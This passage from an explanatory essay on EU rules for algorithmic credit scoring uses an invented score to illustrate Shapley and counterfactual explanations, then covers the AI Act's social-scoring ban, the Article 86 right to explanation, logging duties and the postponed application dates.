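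The two cases aren't exactly parallel, because the GDPR does not govern criminal sentencing, and a human judge sentenced Loomis and later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. Still, the maker of COMPAS did not have to show its trade secret to anyone in a case about six years in prison, even though the Austrian agency has to show its own to a judge in a case about €10 a month.

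### Two exact explanations of one score

The CJEU did not prescribe a method of explanation. Two common ones are easy to try on an invented credit score. Every applicant starts with 45 points and needs 60 to get a contract:

| Factor | Effect on score | This applicant | Average applicant | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years at current address | +2 per year | 3 | 5 | −4 |
| Monthly income | +10 per €1,000 | €2,000 | €2,500 | −5 |
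| Missed payments | −15 each | 0 | 0.4 | +6 |
| Lives in a district with many defaults | −20 | Yes | 20% do | −16 |

The applicant scores 45 + 6 + 20 − 0 − 20 = 51, so the company refuses her. The average score is 45 + 10 + 25 − 6 − 4 = 70.

*Shapley values*, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, divide the difference between an applicant's score and the average score among the factors. One starts with the average applicant and replaces one factor at a time with the real applicant's value. The resulting change in the score can depend on the order of replacement, so a factor's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. For example, suppose a score is 10 points lower for people who are both under 25 and new to their address, and such a person is compared with an applicant who is neither. Replacing the first factor changes nothing, and replacing the second lowers the score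 by 10 points. Each factor comes second in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of −5.

In a purely additive score like the one in the table, the order makes no difference, and the formula is simple:

Shapley value = weight × (applicant's value − average value)

For income, this gives 10 × (2 − 2.5) = −5. The four values add up to −19, which is the gap between 70 and 51.

A *counterfactual* explanation gives the smallest change that would have altered the outcome. The applicant is 9 points short, so any one of these changes would have been enough:

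- €900 more income a month, since 9 / 10 = 0.9 thousand euros
- 4.5 more years at her address, since 9 / 2 = 4.5
- a home in another district, which would have raised her score to 71

Which change is smallest depends on how one weighs a change in euros against a change in years or a move to a new house, and there is no purely arithmetic way to choose those weights. A counterfactual also reveals little about the formula, so it appeals to companies that keep the formula as a trade secret.

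Both explanations are accurate, but the score is still unjust, at least on the view that people should not have to answer for their neighbours' debts. This applicant has never missed a payment. She would have got the contract if she lived elsewhere with the same income, payment record and years at her address. If people in her district do default more often, that is evidence that the score predicts well, but not that it treats her fairly. If the district's boundary also follows an ethnic one, the score may discriminate against an ethnic group without using ethnicity as a factor.

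An accurate explanation can even hide the problem. If the company compares the applicant with the average applicant *from her own district*, the district's Shapley value is −20 × (1 − 1) = 0. If the company tells her only that another €900 a month would have been enough, that is true, but she never learns that her address lowered her score by 20 points. This second explanation should fail the CJEU's test, because it doesn't show her which of her data the company used. A list of the four factors with their effects would probably pass, but it wouldn't make the score fairer.

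People can also use explanations to game a score. If the applicant registers at her aunt's address in another district, she gets the contract without becoming any more likely to pay. This is causal Goodhart again, with a customer instead of a policy manipulating the proxy. Companies therefore have a defensible reason to keep their scoring secret, although a score that someone can game by changing their address probably didn't measure reliability very well.

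### The ban on social scoring

The EU's AI Act, a separate law from 2024, goes beyond explanation and bans some scores outright. Its Article 5 prohibits selling or using an AI system for "social scoring" under these conditions:

1. The system evaluates or classifies people or groups over a certain period of time.
2. It does so by their social behaviour, or by personal characteristics that it knows, infers or predicts.
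3. The score leads to people being treated worse, either in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or in a way that is unjustified or disproportionate to their behaviour.

*Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion for the Austrian social ministry, summarises the European Commission's guidelines on the ban. Under the guidelines, the first two conditions apply very broadly, so paying bills late counts as social behaviour and a home address counts as a personal characteristic. One example of a banned system is one that selects tax returns for closer checks partly by the taxpayer's social habits. Another is a system that rates families to find children at risk and counts the parents' missed doctor's appointments and traffic offences against them.

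The ban does not affect lawful evaluations for a specific purpose, and ordinary credit scoring will usually qualify. The score in the table is harder to classify. The district is a personal characteristic under the Commission's reading, and a lawyer could argue that the behaviour of someone who always pays does not justify refusing her a contract. The company would reply that estimating defaults is a legitimate purpose and that the district helps it do so. A court would then have to decide whether the score is justified. It could avoid that question if CK wanted only an explanation.

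Other laws restrict what may go into a score. According to Wendehorst and Dorffner, new EU rules on consumer credit require lenders to assess people using relevant and accurate information about their finances, such as income and spending. Lenders may not use data from social networks or sensitive data such as health records.

### The right to an explanation and the duty to keep logs

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from the company or authority that *uses* an AI system, which in CK's case would be the phone company. The right applies if:

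- the system is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring, exams, public benefits and credit scoring, but not the detection of financial fraud;
- the user of the system made the decision on the basis of its output;
- the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The person can then ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This right doesn't cover safety systems for critical infrastructure, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. EU or national laws can also make further exceptions.

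Because of that last condition, AlgoSoc expects Article 86 to remain secondary to the GDPR. Wendehorst and Dorffner agree that the SCHUFA ruling removed much of the need for Article 86, but think it still reaches further because it also covers decisions by people who rely on a machine's output. For example, if a clerk reviews every application and nearly always follows the score, Article 86 might apply where the GDPR's rule does not.

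Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and major changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, the Act lists the minimum a log must contain, including the input that led to a match and who verified it. The Act has no such list for credit scoring. A log could therefore meet the requirement without containing enough to recompute a particular customer's score. Such a log would fall well short of a sufficient record in Brandes's sense.

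In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the Act's rules, partly because the technical standards were late. As of December 2026, the dates for systems on the high-risk list are:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on social scoring (Article 5) | 2 February 2025 |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 |
| Logging (Article 12) | 2 December 2027 |
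| Duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved (Article 26) | 2 December 2027 |

Probably no one can use Article 86 yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. People may also not know there is anything to ask about, because the duty to tell them starts on the same date. A Bulgarian court has already asked the CJEU whether Article 86 lets a consumer demand the algorithm behind an automated decision. According to Covington's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the court also asked whether judges can order a company to hand over its source code and whether a consumer can insist on human review. Smith (2026) argued in May, in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, that neither this case nor a second one could yet succeed under Article 86.

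The amended Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although the ban on social scoring covers them regardless. Those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A private credit agency that makes no significant change to its present system's design may therefore never have to keep the logs, and on a literal reading its customers may never get the new right to an explanation. They would still have the right that CK won under the GDPR.
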